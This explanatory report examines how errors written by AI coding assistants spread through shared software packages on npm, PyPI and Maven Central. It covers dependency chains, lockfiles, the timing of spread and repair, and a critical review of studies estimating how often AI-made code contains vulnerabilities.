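# How fast errors from AI coding tools spread through shared software

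## What does it mean for an AI-made error to spread?

Programmers build most software out of packages, which are units of code that other people have already written. A package's author publishes it under a name and a version number in a registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python or Maven Central for Java, and programmers download it with a package manager. The packages that a project needs are its dependencies. Cox (2019) explains in *Our Software Dependency Problem* that a programmer who adds a dependency hands the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining that code to someone else, often a stranger, and exposes the program to every flaw in it.

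AI coding assistants, which range from tools that complete a line to agents that finish whole tasks, now write code inside packages and inside the programs that use them. A flaw (any error in code, whether or not an attacker can use it) can therefore turn up in systems far from the one where an assistant first wrote it. This can happen because other projects use the package that contains the flaw, or because the same assistant repeats the mistake for people who have no connection with one another.

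### One application and two packages

Suppose a clinic's programmers use package A to send patients reminders from their booking application, rather than write that code themselves. Package A in turn uses package B to convert typed text such as "3 March, 2 pm" into a date. A is a direct dependency of the application because the programmers listed it in the project's requirements. B is a transitive, or indirect, dependency because it comes in with A, and the programmers may not know they have it. The application and A are both downstream of B. Cox holds that flaws in indirect dependencies do a program just as much damage as flaws in direct ones, and that many developers have never looked at the full list of their dependencies. Real chains can be much longer and wider.

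Package authors use version numbers to signal what kind of change to expect. npm recommends numbers in three parts. The last part goes up for a bug fix, the middle part for a new feature that breaks nothing, and the first part for a change that may break other people's programs. A project can then state in advance which changes it will take. If A's author writes "^1.4.0" beside B's name, that covers version 1.4.0 and every later release below 2.0.0. This rule is called a version range. Once A's author has set it, later releases of B that fit the range need no further approval from anyone.

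By default, then, a fresh installation of the booking application includes the newest version of B that fits the range set by A. Even if the clinic insists on one exact version of A, it can still receive new versions of B, because A sets that range. Debian's *package-locks*, a copy of a page from npm's manual, describes this problem using a chain of dependencies with the same structure.

npm's remedy is the lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in the chain. According to npm's *package-lock.json*, programmers' own machines, automated builds and deployed systems that share the file all install the same versions. An automated build is a job that a server runs when somebody changes the program. It downloads the dependencies, assembles the program and tests it, and in many teams it also puts the result into service. Without a lockfile, a build at the clinic could carry a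 new release of B into the live booking system on the day B's author published it, although nobody at the clinic had given B a thought. With a lockfile, B stays at its old version until a person or an automatic update tool refreshes the file.

A lockfile protects only the project that keeps it. Since version 12, npm has ignored lockfiles that authors ship inside their packages, so A's author cannot use one to fix the version of B that the clinic installs. Some package managers can also delay new releases. Robert reports in *For sixteen years, npm install executed arbitrary code shipped by any* that pnpm, an alternative to npm, has by default refused releases less than 24 hours old since April 2026. npm offers a similar waiting period but leaves it off by default.

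### Five dates

Now B's maintainer asks a coding assistant to make the package accept dates typed in more ways. The assistant writes a search pattern that handles every ordinary date correctly but takes many minutes on certain long strings of digits. Anyone who types such a string into a form can freeze the server behind it. The maintainer's tests contain only ordinary dates, so they pass, and the maintainer releases the new version.

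| Event | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 3 March | B's maintainer publishes version 1.4.3, which contains the flaw |
| Adoption downstream | 5 March | A programmer at the clinic refreshes the lockfile, and the build installs 1.4.3 |
| Discovery | 20 June | A user of B at another company finds the slow pattern and reports it |
| Repair | 27 June | The maintainer publishes 1.4.4 with a safe pattern |
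| Adoption of the repair | 15 September | The clinic refreshes its lockfile again and installs 1.4.4 |

Spread is the time from release to adoption downstream, which was two days for the clinic. Each downstream project has its own adoption date, so the spread of 1.4.3 as a whole is a curve showing how many projects had installed it after a day, a week, or a month. Persistence is the time from the day a project adopts the flaw to the day it adopts the repair, which was 194 days for the clinic. Nobody knew of the flaw for the first 107 days, the maintainer then took 7 days to publish a repair, and the clinic took another 80 to install it.

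Both quantities feed into the number of projects exposed at a given moment. If I(t) is the number that have installed the bad version by time t, and R(t) is the number of those that have since moved off it, the number still exposed is

E(t) = I(t) − R(t).

How many places still contain a flaw depends on how fast people remove it as well as how fast it spreads. A slow-spreading flaw can end up in a great many places if hardly anyone removes it, and quick removal may leave little trace of one that spread within hours. The same update habits affect both whether a project picks up a flaw and how long it keeps it. The clinic would have skipped 1.4.3 altogether if it had refreshed its lockfile only in January and July, but it would have kept the flaw for about six months if it had done so only in April and October.

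Spread is timed from the day the maintainer publishes 1.4.3, however long ago the assistant wrote the code, because downstream projects do not ordinarily install code before its release. The same distinction between writing and release applies to repairs. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) separates the day a programmer corrects the source code from the day of the first release with the correction. It also records when the US National Vulnerability Database publishes its entry on the vulnerability, which can happen before any repaired release exists.

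The date of discovery is the hardest of the five to establish. *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) describes a vulnerability's life cycle as introduction, discovery, disclosure to the maintainers, a public advisory, a fix and an exploit, and notes that the moment of discovery may never be recorded. Researchers may have to use the date of the report or the advisory instead, which can be later than the actual discovery.

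Suppose the maintainer had put the repair only into version 2.0.0. A's range excludes that version, so however often the clinic refreshed its lockfile, it would not receive the repair until A's author widened the range. Chinthanet, Kula and colleagues (2019), in *Lags in the Release, Adoption, and Propagation of npm Vulnerability Fixes*, describe a related case, in which a project has to move to a different line of versions to get a fix, and suggest that the work of moving may be one cause of delay. A refreshed lockfile also doesn't prove that the live system has changed. Cox observes that package managers record which versions went into a build, but tracking what is running in production takes separate arrangements.

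### Inherited and repeated flaws

The clinic's flaw is inherited, because it arrived with a package. Suppose a travel agency, a school and a bank, none of which uses B, each ask the same assistant to write date-reading code directly into their own programs. If the assistant tends to produce that slow pattern, all three programs may contain it, which makes it a repeated flaw. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that code-writing models often reuse the same templates and idioms, so their failures in unrelated programs are not independent.

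The two kinds of flaw are repaired differently, though they may look identical to an attacker. A single release, version 1.4.4 of B, can fix every project that inherited the flaw. Each project still has to install it, but an update tool can offer it to them by matching a name and a version number. The travel agency, the school and the bank have no such release to install. Somebody has to find and rewrite the flawed pattern in each program, and finding it at the school doesn't help the bank unless the finder suspects that the same assistant wrote both programs.

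CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, makes much the same distinction. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), products that are vulnerable because they share the faulty code get a single entry, while products that do not share code should get separate entries. The rules also advise against an entry for any product that was never publicly available. The flaw in B would therefore get one entry covering many products. The repeated flaw would get three entries that may not be linked, or no entries if the three programs are private in-house systems. People who rely on the catalogue will therefore see inherited flaws much more clearly than repeated ones.

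The five dates also fit a repeated flaw badly, because it has no common release and each copy has its own dates of writing, discovery and repair. The nearest equivalent to a release date is the day when an assistant that tends to produce the flaw comes into use. After that, the speed of spread depends on how often people ask for that kind of code and how often the assistant repeats the mistake. If the vendor corrects the assistant, new copies stop appearing, but the old ones stay in use.

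The same error can spread by both routes. If the travel agency publishes its date-reading code as a package, everyone who installs that package inherits the repeated flaw.

Copied code is a case in between. A programmer may paste a file from B into a project instead of depending on the package. Cox accepts this for small pieces of code, as long as whoever copies them takes on fixing their bugs. He, Mockus and colleagues (2026) stress in *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* that the copy has no version number and no entry in the project's list of dependencies, so a scanner that reads only declared dependencies cannot connect it with a warning about the original. The copied flaw has the same origin as the clinic's and would fall under the same CVE entry, but repairing it is much closer to repairing a repeated flaw, because the fix in version 1.4.4 will not reach the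 copy.

### Four ways to count

The number of projects that the flaw in B reached depends on whether one counts projects that list the package, those that install the bad version, those that run the faulty code, or those that suffer harm.

A count of B's dependents includes every project that depends on it, directly or through another package. It would include a payroll tool that never had the flaw because its lockfile still holds version 1.4.2. It might also include projects that use B only for testing. *Vulnerable Open Source Dependencies* (2018) separates out dependencies that developers never deploy, since counting them overstates exposure.

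A museum's website with version 1.4.3 installed would be in no danger if it used B only to print dates, not to read them. It would count as an installation but not as a project that runs the faulty code. The clinic runs that code every time a patient types a date. But if its booking form cuts each entry off at twenty characters, nobody can submit a string long enough to freeze the server.

Suppliers have a standard way to state these differences. CISA's *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, sets out five reasons a supplier may give for declaring a product unaffected by a known vulnerability:

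- the product does not include the component;
- it includes the component but not the faulty code;
- it includes the faulty code but can never execute it;
- an attacker cannot control that code;
- built-in protections block the attack.

One example is Heartbleed, a vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. Applications that used the library only to generate random numbers never called the vulnerable code. CISA treats a declaration that an application is unaffected as a claim by whoever wrote it, which customers may or may not accept.

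The evidence gets weaker further down the list. Ordinary scanners compare package versions with the CVE catalogue, but a match proves only that the vulnerable version is present, as *Propagation Model for SSC attacks* (2026) explains. To find out whether a program can run the faulty function, analysts use reachability analysis, which traces which parts of the code can call which others. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) examines the negative results of such tools, which can be wrong when the analysis overlooks a call, such as one made through a function passed as a value. Harm is even harder to count because it is recorded only when somebody notices it and traces the cause.

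For years, installing an npm package could also run its code, because npm automatically ran any install scripts the package included. Version 12, released in July 2026, blocks these scripts unless the project has explicitly allowed them, a change announced in GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026). Faulty code elsewhere in the package can still run as soon as the application calls it.

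### Accidents, vulnerabilities and malware

The slow pattern in B is an honest mistake that an attacker could exploit, which makes it a vulnerability. Other errors, such as a date reader that is one hour out on the night the clocks change, have no security consequence. Malware is deliberate, such as code that an attacker could add to B after taking over the maintainer's account. In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) name both programming errors and malicious actors as sources of the vulnerabilities that packages inherit. All of these travel through the same registries, version ranges and builds, and the package manager handles 1.4.3 as an ordinary new version whichever of them it contains.

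People notice some errors much sooner than others. If the new version crashed every program that used it, complaints would reach the maintainer within hours. The one-hour error might confuse a few patients twice a year. A vulnerability like the slow pattern may cause no symptoms in normal use, so it can go unnoticed until someone looks for it or exploits it. *On the Threat of npm Vulnerable Dependencies in Node.js Applications* (2020) notes that when a vulnerability first enters the code, nobody really knows about it unless someone put it there maliciously.

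A malware author knows the harmful code is there and usually has reason to use it soon. Other people can then notice stolen passwords or strange network traffic. Malware should therefore be discovered sooner on average than an AI coding assistant's accidental error, though attackers also hide their work. Cox reports that malicious code in the npm package event-stream went unnoticed for two and a half months in 2018. Because of this difference, the time it takes to catch malware is a poor guide to how long an assistant's error would go unnoticed, even though both could reach the same user on the same day.

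## How often do AI tools put flaws into shared code?

At least one in twenty recent changes to the most widely used packages carries an AI tool's signature. Nobody has a good measure of how many of those changes contain a flaw. The available studies either count AI code without checking its quality, or check quality in samples that differ a good deal from these packages.

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository and record each change as a commit, with a short message and the author's name. Some coding assistants identify themselves in their commits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally adds a line to the message naming Claude as co-author, and GitHub's Copilot agent commits from its own account. Most estimates of AI's share of the code come from counting these commits.

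### Signed commits

*A Year of AI Disclosure in Critical Packages* (2026) scanned the 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the most-depended-on packages in sixteen registries. The share of commits with an explicit AI marker rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. It passed 3% in February and 5% in March, and has changed little since. Nearly all of the rise came from people declaring that an assistant had helped them. Agents working under their own accounts made 0.41% of commits at the end of the year, almost exactly the same share as at the start.

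Use was very uneven around this average. Only 687 of the 3,533 repositories active during the year had any marked commits, and ten repositories accounted for 41% of all marked commits. Over the year, the marked share was 3.7% for npm packages, 2.6% for PyPI and 1.6% for Maven. It was 6.8% for NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, but nearly all the marked commits there came from Microsoft's own repositories. The scan counts every commit equally, regardless of how many projects depend on the package, so it cannot measure how much AI code a typical downstream project installs.

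Three other counts cover different parts of GitHub. AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026) counted all public commits by week. Horikawa, Li and colleagues' *Agent or Human?* (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established repositories. Amplifying (2026), which publishes an index of coding agents, sampled pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or refuse).

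| Source | What it counts | Period | Share with an AI signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* | Commits behind the most-depended-on packages | July 2026 | 5.3% |
| AI Focus | All public GitHub commits | March 2026 | about 5% |
| Horikawa and colleagues | Commits in 1,226 repositories | June 2025 to August 2026 | about 6% |
| Amplifying | The 1,990 most recent public pull requests | December 2026 | 17.8% |

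The last figure is much higher partly because it is the newest and partly because it counts pull requests, some of which maintainers will refuse. Counting pull requests also picks up different tools than counting commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found that OpenAI's Codex was the largest agent by pull requests but almost absent from commits, and the reverse was true of Claude Code. Horikawa and colleagues chose only repositories in which an agent had opened at least one pull request, which probably raises their figure.

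AI's share of commits may differ from its share of code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Much?* that commits made with an agent's help are larger than those by people alone, which suggests that commit counts understate AI's contribution. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code commit was also larger, changing 60 lines against 21 for commits with no AI signature. But a small number of very large unsigned commits dominate the total, so commits with an AI signature account for 5.5% of lines changed, slightly below their share of commits.

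### What the signatures miss

These figures are all minimums, and the true ones could be much higher. Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories with several methods and found 850,157 Claude Code commits by October 2025. Searching only for Anthropic's own account, as such studies often do, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. Other tools leave almost no trace. In December 2024, 92,276 projects contained a settings file for GitHub Copilot, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed signs of Copilot.

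Whether a signature appears depends heavily on settings. Horikawa and colleagues describe how Claude Code lets users replace its attribution with any text, and how Cursor, an AI code editor, lets them turn it off. The default for crediting Copilot in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor changed in three consecutive releases. A jump in signed commits can therefore result from a changed default as well as from more AI code.

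Counting flaws by commit signature distorts comparisons between tools that sign at different rates. Suppose two assistants each write 10,000 commits and each put a vulnerability into ten of them. If the first signs 90% of its commits and the second 5%, a count by signature would find about nine flaws from the first and one or none from the second, although they are equally prone to error. The unsigned flaws would be counted as human, which also blurs comparisons between AI and human code.

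Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could recognise AI commits once the signatures were removed. Their best detector found about half of the commits that had been signed, and only a third of the commits it flagged had been signed. Most of the useful clues were in the commit messages, since Claude Code's are typically 73 words long, compared with ten for people's. When the researchers matched commits for size and gave a detector only the code changes, it did little better than chance.

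The people involved cannot always establish whether AI wrote the code either. The same researchers describe a contribution to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated. The contributor said AI tools had only provided autocompletion, and there was no signature to show who was right.

### *AI Code in the Wild*

In *AI Code in the Wild*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a detector instead of signatures and reported far more AI code. They examined changes from 2022 to mid-2025 in the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE entries. Their detector classed 25% of Java files and 45% of TypeScript files as AI-written, with other languages in between.

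They also compared the vulnerabilities by type and severity. The detector attributed to AI just over half of the flawed samples they categorized as incorrectly escaped output and 43% of those they categorized as risky cryptography, both far above the average for all types. On the standard severity scale from 0 to 10, the median was 7.0 for flaws classed as AI-made and 7.1 for the rest, and the difference was not statistically significant.

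The detector is too weak to support most of this. On a test set with equal numbers of human and AI files, it was right 71.8% of the time. Its precision (0.716) and recall (0.722) on that set imply that it also classed about 29% of the human files as AI-written. If the same error rates held in real repositories, and p were the true share of AI-written files, the share it flagged would be

flagged share = 0.72p + 0.29(1 − p).

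A repository with no AI code would then have 29% of its files flagged as AI-written. The reported rates for Java (25%) and C (27%) are below that, so they are consistent with no AI code. TypeScript's 45% would correspond to a true share of nearly 40%. If one file in ten were AI-written, humans would have written nearly four in five of the flagged files.

The dates are also hard to believe. Wang and colleagues put AI's contribution at 60–68% throughout 2022, although OpenAI released ChatGPT only late that year. In languages such as C++, Rust and Java, the share flagged as AI-written peaked in the third quarter of 2022 and had fallen to about 19% by early 2023, just as AI assistants were becoming popular. The choice of test files may explain this. The human examples date from 2008 to 2010, and the AI examples are answers that eleven models gave to 165 set tasks. A detector that performs passably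 on those files may partly be distinguishing old code from new. Horikawa and colleagues found that even commits without AI signatures have changed markedly since 2021.

This undermines the severity result in particular. Wang and colleagues attribute more than 75% of the vulnerabilities to people, which leaves less than 25% for AI, again below the false-alarm rate. If many of the "AI" flaws are mislabeled human ones, the two groups will have similar severity even if real AI flaws are more or less severe. The differences between types of vulnerability are somewhat harder to dismiss, because a uniform error rate would shrink such differences rather than create them. But the detector may well make more mistakes on some kinds of code, and certain vulnerabilities are concentrated in certain kinds of code, so its errors could still produce these differences.

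According to the study's abstract, near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects because their developers used the same models. This would matter a great deal for repeated flaws, but the main text reports no test of it. The study sorts vulnerabilities by type, and two projects can have the same type of vulnerability without sharing a line of code. The abstract also states that AI-made defects last longer and reach more repositories, but the main text reports no measurement of either. The findings on repair conflict, since one part of the paper reports that AI introduces more vulnerabilities than it fixes in every language, while another reports that its repair rate is consistently higher than its introduction rate. It seems best to treat the recurring templates as a plausible hypothesis that this study did not test.

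### How often AI code fails a security check

Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, studied only code that credited an AI tool. In February 2024 they searched public GitHub files for comments such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot" and collected 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, more than nine in ten of which credited ChatGPT. They then ran CodeQL, a static analyser that checks source code for known dangerous patterns without running it.

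Of the 7,117 files suitable for analysis, 861 (12.1%) contained at least one recognised security weakness. The rate varied more by programming language than by tool. It was 16–19% for Python files written by ChatGPT or Copilot, about 9% for JavaScript and 3–7% for TypeScript.

We know much more about who wrote this code than about who wrote the files in *AI Code in the Wild*, but not for certain. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment crediting the AI tool as AI-written. The first weakness typically came 43 lines below that comment, so people may have written some of the flawed lines. Schreiber and Tippe also warn that programmers who credit a tool this way may be more likely than most to be students or beginners. They did not run comparable human code through the analyser, so we cannot tell from the 12.1% whether AI code is worse.

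Laboratory tests of newer models produce much higher failure rates. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave 26 programming tasks to four Claude models, ten times in each of two set-ups, and checked the answers with two static analysers. The analysers found no problems in 31% of first drafts from the small Haiku 4.5, the lowest share, and 54% from Opus 4.8, the highest. The security company Veracode tests more than 100 models in a larger series. Trent (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*, reports that models passed an average of 56% of Veracode's security tasks in 2026, up from 55% a year earlier, and that the best model passed 68%. By the end of October, Fadilpašić (2026), in *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*, reported that Claude and GPT-6 topped the ranking and described progress as slow.

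These rates are so far above 12% mainly because the tasks are different. Surikov's tasks all come from a benchmark built around known weaknesses, such as putting a user's input into a database query. Such weaknesses could not arise in much of the code in an ordinary package. The rates also measure first drafts rather than released code. When Surikov gave the models extra guidance along with the analysers' findings and asked for a repair, the number of findings fell by 57% on average, although 18% of these repairs introduced a new kind of finding. The laboratory rates are therefore good evidence that models still readily make security mistakes on tasks prone to them, but a poor guide to how many flaws get through review into a published package.

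AI tools also introduce flaws that are not security problems. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025), which now covers work up to June 2026, reviewed 126 studies. The most commonly reported problems were functional bugs, where a program does the wrong thing, and stability bugs, such as crashes. Functional bugs, such as the date reader that is an hour out, would rarely get a CVE entry.

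### Vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public list of known vulnerabilities in real software that the lab has traced to AI-written code. As of 24 March 2026, it listed 78 vulnerabilities, drawn from 46,831 security advisories published since May 2025. Of the 78, 43 were rated high or critical.

The Vibe Security Radar method works backwards from the repair:

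1. Find the commit that fixed the vulnerability.
2. Use Git's "blame" function, which shows who last changed each line, to find the commit that introduced the faulty code.
3. Check that earlier commit for an AI tool's signature.
4. Have a language model study the fix and judge whether the signed commit really caused the vulnerability.

The method starts from a public fix, which only 24% of the advisories had, so the 78 cases are about 0.7% of roughly 11,200 traceable vulnerabilities. Many vulnerabilities go unnoticed for years, and a large part of those published in 2025 and early 2026 probably date from before coding agents existed. The gap between this 0.7% and the 5% of commits that carry signatures therefore does not show that AI code is unusually safe. AI's share of vulnerabilities would keep rising for some time even if AI code were exactly as safe as human code.

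The rapid growth in cases is equally hard to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports that the monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March. Over much the same period, commits co-signed by Claude Code in the most-depended-on packages rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, according to *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages*. The number of flaws in signed code will rise as the amount of signed code grows, even if its quality stays the same.

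Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, acknowledges that the list favours tools that leave signatures. In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Zhao attributes the large share of Claude Code and Copilot partly to their having the clearest signatures, though Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that the true number was probably five to ten times the count, or 400 to 700 cases. The main example is OpenClaw, an AI agent program with more than 300 advisories whose developers are known to rely heavily on AI. The team could confirm only about 20 cases there because the developers had removed most of the signatures. The multiplier is an informed guess based on projects like this one, not on a sample of unsigned code.

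The team hopes to fill the gap with models that recognise AI code from the code alone. This looks difficult, given how badly Horikawa and colleagues' detectors did without commit messages.

Georgia Tech SSLab calls its numbers "a strict lower bound", which is slightly too strong because the list may include some wrong attributions. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) points out that blame-based tools struggle to identify the commit that introduced a vulnerability, since the last person to change a line may only have moved or reformatted it. The language model's check should remove many of these errors, and the missing signatures are very likely the bigger problem, so the real total is probably well above 78.

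Invented vulnerabilities are a newer problem for anyone who counts CVE entries. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 entries from one GitHub repository and found that AI had made up 54 of them. A simple count of new entries would include all of these, but the Radar's method should exclude most of them because a flaw that never existed has no real fix to trace.

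Few of the listed cases are clearly in shared packages. Of ten recent entries on the Georgia Tech SSLab page, five concern OpenClaw and three concern other applications. The remaining two are in code that programmers build into their own products. One is in PDFME, a library for producing PDFs, where a maliciously compressed file can exhaust a system's memory. The other is in wolfSSL, an encryption library, where an attacker with physical access to a device that uses certain small processors could disturb the computation and so compromise secret keys.

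The team links both flaws to Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition. The entries describe what an attacker could do but mention no actual attack. The evidence of AI authorship is a signature on the commit, plus a language model's judgement that the commit caused the flaw. This is reasonable evidence that Devin contributed to the change, but it does not show how much of the design came from the person who assigned the task or what the reviewers saw before they accepted it.

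## How many projects can one flawed package reach?

A flaw in a typical package reaches a few other packages or none, but a flaw in one of the most connected packages can reach more than a hundred thousand. Researchers get these numbers by mapping which packages depend on which. The maps show where package managers would install the faulty code, and code is installed far more often than it is run.

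### Counting a package's dependents

Every package in a registry comes with a list of its direct dependencies, so researchers can map the whole registry without downloading any code. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) did this for npm. It represents the map at time t as a graph G(t) = (P, E), where P is the set of package names and E is the set of links from each package to its direct dependencies. A package's reach is the number of other packages that depend on it, either directly or through other packages.

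To find it, one collects the packages that list the starting package, then the packages that list those, and carries on until a round finds nothing new. Suppose six published packages make some use of B, the date converter from the clinic example:

| Package | Depends directly on | Found in round |
|---|---|---|
| A (reminders) | B | 1 |
| C (calendars) | B | 1 |
| D | A | 2 |
| E | A and C | 2 |
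| F | C | 2 |
| G | F | 3 |

B reaches six packages, counting E once even though two routes lead to it. C reaches three, A two and F one, while D, E and G reach none. The average over all seven packages is 12/7, or about 1.7.

The average number of dependencies per package, direct and indirect, is also 12/7. The two averages always match across a whole network, because each pair of a package and one of its dependencies adds one to both totals. The maximums can differ greatly. In this network, one package reaches six others, but none has more than three dependencies.

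The clinic's booking application is missing from the table because the clinic never published it. Registry counts leave out private applications, even though a patient would encounter the frozen server through one. A map of package names also ignores versions, so it includes packages whose version ranges exclude the flawed release. More recent studies deal with this by working out which version of each dependency a package would bring in.

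### npm in 2018 and since

Zimmermann and colleagues mapped npm as of April 2018, with 676,539 packages and 4.5 million links between them. The top five packages each reached between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or 20–25% of the registry. Only about 24,500 packages reached ten or more others. The event-stream package, which attackers compromised later that year, reached 5,466, and 1,165 other packages reached at least as many.

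The paper reports an average reach of about 230 packages and an average of about 80 dependencies. By its definitions these averages should be equal, so at least one probably covers a different set of packages. Both are far smaller than the reach of the top five packages.

Control over packages was even more concentrated, since one person often maintains many of them. Zimmermann and colleagues found 391 maintainers who each reached more than 10,000 other packages through the ones they maintained, and 20 maintainers who together reached over half of npm. They were concerned about stolen accounts, but a maintainer who uses the same coding assistant for every package could also make the same mistake in several of them.

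Robinson and colleagues published the largest recent count in 2026. They drew 1.5 million package names at random from a list of npm's 3.9 million, dated 5 September 2023. After they removed packages that were no longer available or were only placeholders, 1,077,946 remained. They used Google's deps.dev service to find all the dependencies of each package's default version, then looked these up in two vulnerability databases.

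The study found a known vulnerability somewhere among the dependencies of 232,836 packages, or 21.6%. Another 38.7% of the packages had no dependencies, so they could not inherit a vulnerability. Among packages that did have dependencies, the share was about 35%.

The study found 2.15 million cases of 1,515 vulnerabilities. Seven vulnerabilities accounted for a quarter of the cases, and 23 accounted for half. The most common, CVE-2023-44270, affected 24,882 packages, or 2.3% of the sample. If it affected the same share of all npm packages, the total would be around 65,000.

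One package can account for several cases, and cases accumulate in packages with very large dependency sets. CVE-2023-44270 alone produced 179,098 cases, about seven for each package it affected, and those packages had 812 dependencies on average. Fixing the 20 most common vulnerabilities would remove 47% of all cases but leave only 16% of the affected packages free of known vulnerabilities, because most of the others had also inherited other vulnerabilities.

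The study also reports a "propagation ratio" of 3.6, which it describes as the number of other packages that each affected package influences. This seems to be a mistake, because the figure is 50% divided by 13.9%. Both percentages measure how much of the network certain groups of packages cover, so their ratio does not count a package's dependents.

The list of names is now more than three years old and leaves out every package created since, including any published with the help of coding agents. Robinson and colleagues describe the network that AI-made flaws now enter, but they did not look at who or what wrote the code.

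### Maven Central

Several 2025 studies of Maven Central used the same snapshot from 30 August 2024. In *Decoding Dependency Risks*, Nachuma, Hossan and colleagues (2025) examined the latest release of each of the 635,003 packages and found that 31.4% had a vulnerable direct dependency. When they followed dependency chains for two levels, vulnerabilities in indirect dependencies affected 60.2% of the releases, and at three levels, 62.9%.

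Ul Haq, Wang and Allison (2025), in *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central*, examined about 4.1 million releases, including old ones. They found that 1% contained a vulnerability of their own and another 46.8% only inherited at least one. The vulnerabilities originated in 1,411 packages. On average, 17,993 releases depended on such a package directly, and 142,948 depended on it through one intermediary. These figures are so high partly because they count releases, and the average Maven package has about 22. Despite the high averages, 292 vulnerable packages had no dependents.

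Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025), in *Out of Sight, Still at Risk*, followed the chains for ten steps. They recorded 3,046 cases in the vulnerable packages themselves and 184,579 one step away. The number peaked at 482,524 five steps away and was still 149,685 at ten. These figures are compatible with Nachuma and colleagues' finding that a third level adds less than three percentage points, because Nachuma and colleagues count a package once however many vulnerabilities it inherits, while Przymus and colleagues count each vulnerability separately. Most packages that inherit any vulnerability do so within two levels, and deeper levels mainly add more vulnerabilities to those same packages.

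Maven Central also has a small number of very highly connected packages. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman, 2025) reports that the number of connections per package roughly follows a power law in its upper range. This means that packages become rarer by a constant factor each time the number of connections doubles, so extremely connected packages are uncommon, but much less so than under a bell curve. The sample starts from the 5,000 packages with the most incoming links and expands outwards, so it is good evidence about the centre of the network but poor evidence about how many packages are at the edge. This sampling method also largely explains why 99.8% of the sample forms a single connected network.

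Some of the central packages, such as JUnit and Hamcrest, are testing tools, so a flaw in one could reach a great many projects but hardly any running systems.

Registries differ in how much a typical project pulls in. Arafat (2025), in *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, compared 50 popular projects from each of ten registries, including Cargo, which serves the Rust language:

| Registry | Direct dependencies (average) | Indirect dependencies (average) | Total |
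|---|---|---|---|
| npm | 30.9 | 52.8 | 83.7 |
| Maven Central | 5.4 | 74.9 | 80.3 |
| Cargo | 13.7 | 15.1 | 28.8 |
| PyPI | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.2 |

Arafat stresses that Maven projects have far more indirect dependencies for each direct one than npm projects do. Their total dependency counts are nearly the same, however, because npm projects list many more packages directly. Across a whole network, the average number of packages that a package depends on equals the average number that depend on it. The totals therefore suggest that a flaw in a Python package reaches fewer others on average than one in an npm or Maven package, but this evidence is weak because it comes from only fifty popular projects per registry.

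### Installed but never run

In the example, B's flaw is in the function that reads dates. C uses B only to print dates, so it cannot run the faulty code. Neither can F or G, which depend on B only through C. Package A offers two functions. One uses B's date reader to understand patients' replies, and the other uses B to print a date in a reminder. D calls the first function. E calls only the second, so it installs the faulty date reader but never runs it. Counting every package that depends on B gives six affected packages, while tracing function calls gives two, A and D.

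Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, made both counts for about three million Maven releases published between September 2021 and September 2022. They treated a function as faulty if programmers had changed it to fix a vulnerability. For each release and all its dependencies, they built a call graph, a map of which functions can call which others. They counted a release as affected if any path led from its own code to a faulty function. The analysis took about two months on a large server.

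About 1.1 million releases had a vulnerable package among their dependencies. Only about 14,000 of them (1.2%) had a path to the faulty code.

The two methods also rank the importance of vulnerabilities differently. A flaw in netty-codec-http, a networking package, was present in the dependencies of 142,177 releases, but only 90 of them could call the faulty code. A flaw in dom4j, which processes XML documents, was present in the dependencies of 47,820 releases, of which 1,438 could call the faulty code. The netty flaw was therefore in the dependencies of three times as many releases, but 16 times as many could call the faulty dom4j code.

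A dependency's distance from a project matters more when one traces the calls between them. Only 31% of the 1.1 million releases had a vulnerable direct dependency, but direct dependencies alone accounted for 56% of the releases with a call path to faulty code, and the first three levels of dependencies accounted for 94%. Many of the distant cases in the Maven studies are therefore probably harmless.

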